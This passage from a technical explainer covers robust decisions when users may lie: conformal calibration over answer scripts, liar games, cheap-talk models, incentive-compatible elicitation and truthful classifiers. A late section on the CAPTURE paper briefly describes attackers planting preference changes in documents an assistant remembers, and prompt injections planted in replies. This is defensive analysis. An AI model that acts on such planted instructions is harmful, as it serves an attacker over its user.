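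The operator can run every calibration case through all eight sequences and record the true answer's score at the end of each. One option is then to calibrate a separate threshold for each sequence at an error rate of α/8. By a union bound, the chance that any of the eight sets misses the truth is at most the sum of their error rates, 8 × α/8 = α.

Alternatively, the operator can keep only the highest of each case's eight scores and compute a single threshold at α. By the worst-score argument for altered inputs, this gives the same guarantee:

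P(the set contains the truth under every answer script) ≥ 1 − α.

This is derived from that argument, not from a published experiment. It requires the system to choose its questions by the same fixed rule in calibration and in use. If the system may stop early, the operator also has to include the scores after zero, one and two answers, which makes 15 scores per case.

With 799 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the union bound sets each sequence's threshold at its 790th smallest score, which leaves nine cases above it. Across the eight sequences, at most 72 different cases can exceed a threshold. Worst-score calibration sets a single threshold at the 720th smallest worst score, which leaves 79 cases above it. The difference grows when the same hard cases have high scores under several sequences, because the union bound counts them once for each sequence.

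The table shows two extremes for a large calibration set, assuming the true answer's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 under each sequence. The set sizes are for the ten-label example in the section on smoothing, where the probabilities range from 0.62 down to 0.004.

| How a case's eight scores are related | Union-bound threshold | Worst-score threshold | Labels kept, union bound | Labels kept, worst score |
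|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.9875 | 0.900 | 7 | 2 |
| Independent | 0.9875 | 0.987 | 7 | 7 |

If the eight scores are identical, the replies make no difference and asking is pointless. Useful questions fall between the two rows, so the real saving is smaller than the first row shows.

Worst-score calibration never gives larger sets than a union bound with one threshold for all sequences, but a union bound with a separate threshold for each sequence can give smaller sets than worst-score calibration after harmless replies. The operator can avoid this disadvantage by converting each score to its rank among scores for the same sequence on separate data, then calibrating on the worst rank.

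The union bound also needs more data, at least 79 calibration cases for three questions and 10,239 for ten, while worst-score calibration needs nine for either. Both methods still have to run the model on every sequence of answers, which means 1,024 runs per case for ten questions. Free-text replies can't all be listed, so the operator would have to offer fixed choices or find an upper limit on the scores.

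If the system acts without review only when the prediction set has one member, a user who wants a wrong decision can get one in at most a fraction α of cases, whatever script they choose. If a wrong decision is worth 1 to the user, their average gain from wrong decisions is at most α. Coverage doesn't limit what a user gains by exaggerating to skip a review when the decision they get is correct anyway.

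This limit is again an average over all cases, so all 50 of the pharmacy's patients on nitrates could still lie successfully. The operator can give the label "refer because of nitrates" its own threshold, calibrated on these patients' worst scores. On average, at most one in ten of them could then get the referral removed by lying. But if the model relies heavily on the reply, the threshold will be so loose that the referral also stays in the sets of many honest patients, whose cases a pharmacist will have to review.

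### Redundant questions

Another approach is to ask enough questions to recover the truth even if some answers are false. Mathematicians study this as the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player thinks of a number and the other has to identify it with yes-or-no questions, some of which the first player may answer falsely. Stanisław Ulam asked how many questions are needed to find a number between 1 and one million if the first player may lie once. Without lies, 20 are enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 are needed if one lie is allowed.

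A counting argument shows why 24 are too few. With q questions, each number can lead to q + 1 different strings of answers: the truthful one, and one for each position where the lie could occur. No two numbers may share a string, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. There are 2^q strings altogether, so

N(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

For a million numbers and 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side is about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, they are 26 million and 33.6 million.

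*A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a strategy that needs only 25 questions. The first 20 ask for the number's binary digits. One number, the leading candidate, then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. The next question asks whether the number is in a group containing the leading candidate and 11 of the others. If the answer is "no", the leading candidate and the nine numbers outside the group each conflict with exactly one answer. Whichever of these ten is correct, the one allowed lie has been used, so four more questions are enough to find it. If the answer is "yes", the leading candidate and the 11 others in the group remain, and the questioner repeats the step with a smaller group. Asking for each digit until one answer has come up twice would take up to 41 questions.

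Prediction sets usually have far fewer than a million members. The table shows how many questions it takes to find the true member, and the chance of failure if each answer independently has a 2% chance of being false.

| Members in the set | Questions, no lies | Chance of failure | Questions, one lie allowed | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 4.0% | 5 | 0.4% |
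| 8 | 3 | 5.9% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 20 | 33% | 25 | 8.9% |

For a set of four, three extra questions reduce the loss caused by false answers from 4 percentage points to 0.4. This works when the false answers are independent slips, but a user who misunderstands a question may misunderstand it again when the system rewords it.

If the user may lie up to e times, each number can produce one string for every way of placing at most e lies among q answers. The bound becomes

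N × [1 + q + C(q, 2) + … + C(q, e)] ≤ 2^q,

where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the q answers. For a million numbers, this requires at least 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three. Cicalese and Rossi (2017), in *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game*, note that when N is a power of two, the bound can be met exactly for any fixed number of lies, with finitely many exceptions.

The user may be able to lie in only one direction, for example by denying a symptom but never inventing one. *Two-batch liar games on a general bounded channel* (Ellis and Nyman, 2009) implies that for large q this restriction doubles the number of candidates the questioner can distinguish for each lie allowed, which saves about one question per lie. The paper also shows that a questioner who sees the answers only twice, after a large first batch and after a smaller second one, does almost as well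 as one who adapts after every answer.

### When the number of lies grows with the questions

A fixed number of lies is a doubtful assumption for a long conversation, since more questions give the user more chances to lie. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, instead let the user lie in up to a share r of the answers. Whether the questioner can be certain of finding the number then depends on the exact rule:

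| Rule for the liar | The questioner can win if |
|---|---|
| The share of lies may not exceed r at any point in the game | r is below 1/2 |
| The share may not exceed r by the end | r is below 1/3 |
| As above, but the liar sees all the questions before answering | r is below 1/4 |

The number of questions needed grows in proportion to log N below these thresholds, but above them no number of questions is enough once there are more than a few candidates.

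The threshold of 1/3 comes from a strategy in which the liar tracks three candidates. Any yes-or-no question puts at least two of them on the same side, so the liar can always give an answer that contradicts at most one. Suppose the questioner asks 99 questions and the liar may lie 33 times. Ruling out one candidate takes 34 answers against it, which leaves at most 65 to count against the other two. The liar can spread these so that neither gets more than 33, and both candidates are still possible at the end.

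If the questions are fixed in advance, each candidate has its own string of truthful answers. The right candidate can always be identified despite rq lies only if any two strings differ in more than 2rq places. Long strings in a large collection can't all differ from one another in much more than half their places, which gives the threshold of r = 1/4.

Reaching these thresholds may require questions that no real user could answer, such as whether a number is on a list of half a million arbitrary numbers. *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) studies simpler questions. If the questioner asks only for single binary digits and a tenth of the answers may be lies, the questioner can handle at most 512 candidates. Each digit is a separate fact, so the questioner has to ask for it more times than there are possible lies, and that number grows with the total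 number of questions.

Questions that narrow a category work much better because later answers can check earlier ones. The questioner asks whether the number is in the left half of the current range and, after a "no", whether it is in the right half. If both answers are "no", then at least one of these two answers or the earlier answer that led to this range must be false. The questioner discards all three and goes back to the wider range. Dhagat and colleagues show that this works for any r below 1/3. With a million candidates and r = 0.1, it takes up to 59 questions. A chatbot could use the same method by going back a step when a customer rejects every option within a category they had chosen.

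Redundancy fails if there is no limit on lies. A user who may lie in every answer can produce all 2^q answer strings for every candidate, so the counting bound becomes N × 2^q ≤ 2^q, which allows only one candidate. For example, a patient who wants to hide nitrate use can answer every question exactly as a patient who doesn't take nitrates would, so asking more questions won't reveal a contradiction.

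The game suits laboratory measurements better than lying users, because repeating a failed experiment may give a different result, whereas a determined liar repeats the same false answer. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani, 2023) applies the game to experiments that test whether two objects belong to the same group.

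### Why unchecked answers carry little information

Crawford and Sobel explained in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) why people learn little from unverified statements when their interests conflict with the speaker's. Suppose a patient knows how severe their pain is on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The doctor wants to give a dose equal to the severity, but the patient wants 0.1 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the dose given and the dose they want, and the patient can say anything without penalty.

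If the doctor believed exact numbers, every patient would add 0.1, so the doctor would stop believing them. The doctor can rely only on a rough distinction. Patients below 0.3 say "mild" and get a dose of 0.15, the average severity in that group. The others say "severe" and get 0.65. A patient at exactly 0.3 wants a dose of 0.4, which is halfway between the two doses, so nobody has a reason to switch.

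If patients want b more than the doctor wants to give, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero at b = 0.25. From that point on, the doctor learns nothing from patients' statements and does best to give everyone 0.5.

The pharmacy's question is even less useful in this model, because every patient wants the drug whether or not they take nitrates. All of them would say they don't, so the pharmacy would ignore the answer. In reality, many people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, so the answer does provide some information. But a guarantee against strategic users can't rely on that honesty.

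### Making truthful answers pay

If a system asks users what they want, its operator can sometimes reward honest answers by giving users what they say they prefer. This becomes harder when each answer affects the next question. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies the problem in economic experiments that measure how much a gamble is worth to a person. The experimenter offers the person a price list, which is a series of choices between the gamble and a sure amount. At the end, the experimenter draws one of the questions at random and gives the person whatever they chose.

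Suppose the sure amounts run from $10 to $70 in steps of $10, and the gamble is worth $30 to the person. To save time, the experimenter uses a binary search, starting in the middle and moving up or down after each answer. The table shows what happens if the person tells the truth and if they answer as though the gamble were worth $50.

| | First offer | Second offer | Third offer | Average value |
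|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | $40, accepts | $20, takes the gamble ($30) | $30, accepts | $33.33 |
| Lying | $40, takes the gamble ($30) | $60, accepts | $50, accepts | $46.67 |

Lying gains $13.33, because turning down $40 leads the experimenter to offer more. A customer could lie in the same way when a chatbot negotiates a refund by asking what they would accept.

In Echenique and Prasad's solution, the payment depends only on the value the search ends with. The person gets either that amount or the gamble, and the probability of getting the amount falls as the amount rises. For someone who values the gamble at $30, ending at $40 has an expected gain of $10 times the probability of being paid $40, and ending at $50 has an expected gain of $20 times the probability of being paid $50. If the probability more than halves at each step, the most profitable lie is to overstate the value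 by one step. People still lie, but the experimenter can correct for this and infer the true value to within a step or so.

This allows a binary search instead of raising the offer one step at a time. The number of questions then grows as log(1/ε) rather than 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Finding the value to within 1% of the range takes about eight questions instead of up to 200.

However, the rewards become tiny. Even if the probability only halves at each step, it is below one in 500,000 by the twentieth amount. The general theorem, which covers people with different attitudes to money, requires a much steeper fall. With 200 steps, each probability must be less than 1/400 of the one before. That condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but people are unlikely to answer carefully for such small rewards.

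Echenique and Prasad also give a method for learning what probabilities a person assigns to n possible events. It pays people using a scoring rule under which they expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. With high probability, no strategy gains more than a chosen amount τ over telling the truth. The number of questions grows roughly as n^(3/2) log n times the logarithm of the required precision, so for a given n, halving τ adds a fixed number of questions.

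These methods work because the person's own choice determines what they get. A patient who denies taking nitrates has made no choice that the pharmacy could reward, so it has to check some of the answers. Suppose a successful lie is worth g, a discovered lie costs the user L, and the pharmacy checks a random share d of answers before acting. Lying is then worth (1 − d)g − dL on average, which is zero or less if

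d ≥ g/(g + L).

If the penalty for being caught is four times what the lie would gain, checking one answer in five is enough to remove the expected gain from lying. A penalty that large would also fall on patients who made an honest mistake, and it doesn't deter anyone who can open a new account.

### Evidence that users can withhold but not fake

Users can make up answers to questions. They can't easily forge a signed test result, but they can withhold one. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) study decision rules for this situation. They call a rule truthful if users can never get a better decision by removing items from their files, which leaves them no reason to withhold anything.

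In their example, a college accepts scores from two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. The college wants to accept applicants who send only a high ACT score, but refuse those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It can't do both, because an applicant in the second group can leave out the SAT score and look exactly like one in the first. The most accurate rule here refuses both groups, which is unfair to applicants who took only the ACT.

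The problem arises only because some honest applicants lack a score. If every applicant had both scores, the college could refuse incomplete applications, and everyone would submit both.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful rule consists of one or more tests and accepts any applicant who passes at least one. Each test uses a fixed list of items and fails anyone who is missing one of them. Submitting an extra item can therefore get an applicant accepted but can't get them rejected.

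One of their methods is a version of logistic regression, which adds up weighted items to get a score. They code every item as zero or positive and allow no negative weights, so leaving something out can never raise the total. They tested it on four credit data sets, after deleting a fifth of the values at random to imitate applicants who lack information. The table compares it with ordinary logistic regression, with missing values replaced by typical ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

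| Data | Ordinary, nothing withheld | Ordinary, users withhold | Truthful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

On two data sets, the ordinary rule did little better than guessing when simulated users withheld unfavourable items. The truthful rule was at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary rule was with honest users. It keeps that accuracy only if the items are genuine.

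So the pharmacy's system can't treat the absence of a nitrate prescription from a patient's documents as evidence of safety, because the patient may have left it out. It should remove "refer to a doctor" only after seeing a document that covers all the patient's prescriptions and lists no nitrates.

Asking for evidence also lets worst-score calibration produce smaller prediction sets. A user with three documents can submit eight different selections, and three yes-or-no questions also allow eight answer sequences. But every selection consists of true information, so the true answer's worst score is likely to be lower than when users can invent replies, which allows a stricter threshold.

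### When a question is worth asking

Each extra question also takes users' time. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, give a rule for when a question is worth the time, for assistants that remember users' preferences. When such an assistant reads that a user now wants short answers without code, the user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the statement in a document.

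The assistant can decide from what it already knows, such as where the statement came from. Their first theorem limits how well this can work. Let d be the total variation distance between what the assistant sees for genuine statements and for planted ones. For any rule it uses,

(share of planted statements accepted) + (share of genuine statements rejected) ≥ 1 − d.

If an attacker imitates genuine changes well enough that d is 0.2, an assistant that rejects 10% of genuine changes will accept at least 70% of planted ones.

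Asking the user gives the assistant new information. Suppose a question costs κ, measured as a fraction of the harm done by a wrong decision, and the reply is wrong with probability ε. Let e be the chance that the assistant's best decision without asking is wrong. If the assistant follows the reply whenever it asks, it should ask when

e > κ + ε.

With κ = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, the assistant should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds 15%. The proof compares the expected loss from deciding immediately, which is e, with the expected loss from asking and following the reply, which is κ + ε.

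The theorem assumes that ε is the same for genuine and planted statements and that the attacker can't influence the reply. Both assumptions are reasonable if an honest user replies to a question about someone else's text, through a channel the attacker can't reach. The prompt-injection attacks in the previous section broke the second assumption by planting instructions in the reply.

The rule can increase the system's loss if the person answering is the liar. Suppose 30% of the claims that reach this point are false, and everyone who made a false claim confirms it when asked. A system that follows the replies accepts every claim, so it is wrong 30% of the time and also incurs a loss of 0.05 for asking. Its total loss is 0.35, compared with 0.30 for accepting the claims without asking. An operator who had measured an ε of 2% on honest users would calculate a loss of only 0.07 and ask every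 time.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about ε is partly circular, because they define a genuine change partly by what the user confirms. When they replayed the histories of 40 real users, they used stored labels as the replies, so ε was zero. They report how well the system chose when to ask, but these results don't show how accurately real users would reply. An operator applying the rule has to measure ε separately for users who could gain by lying.
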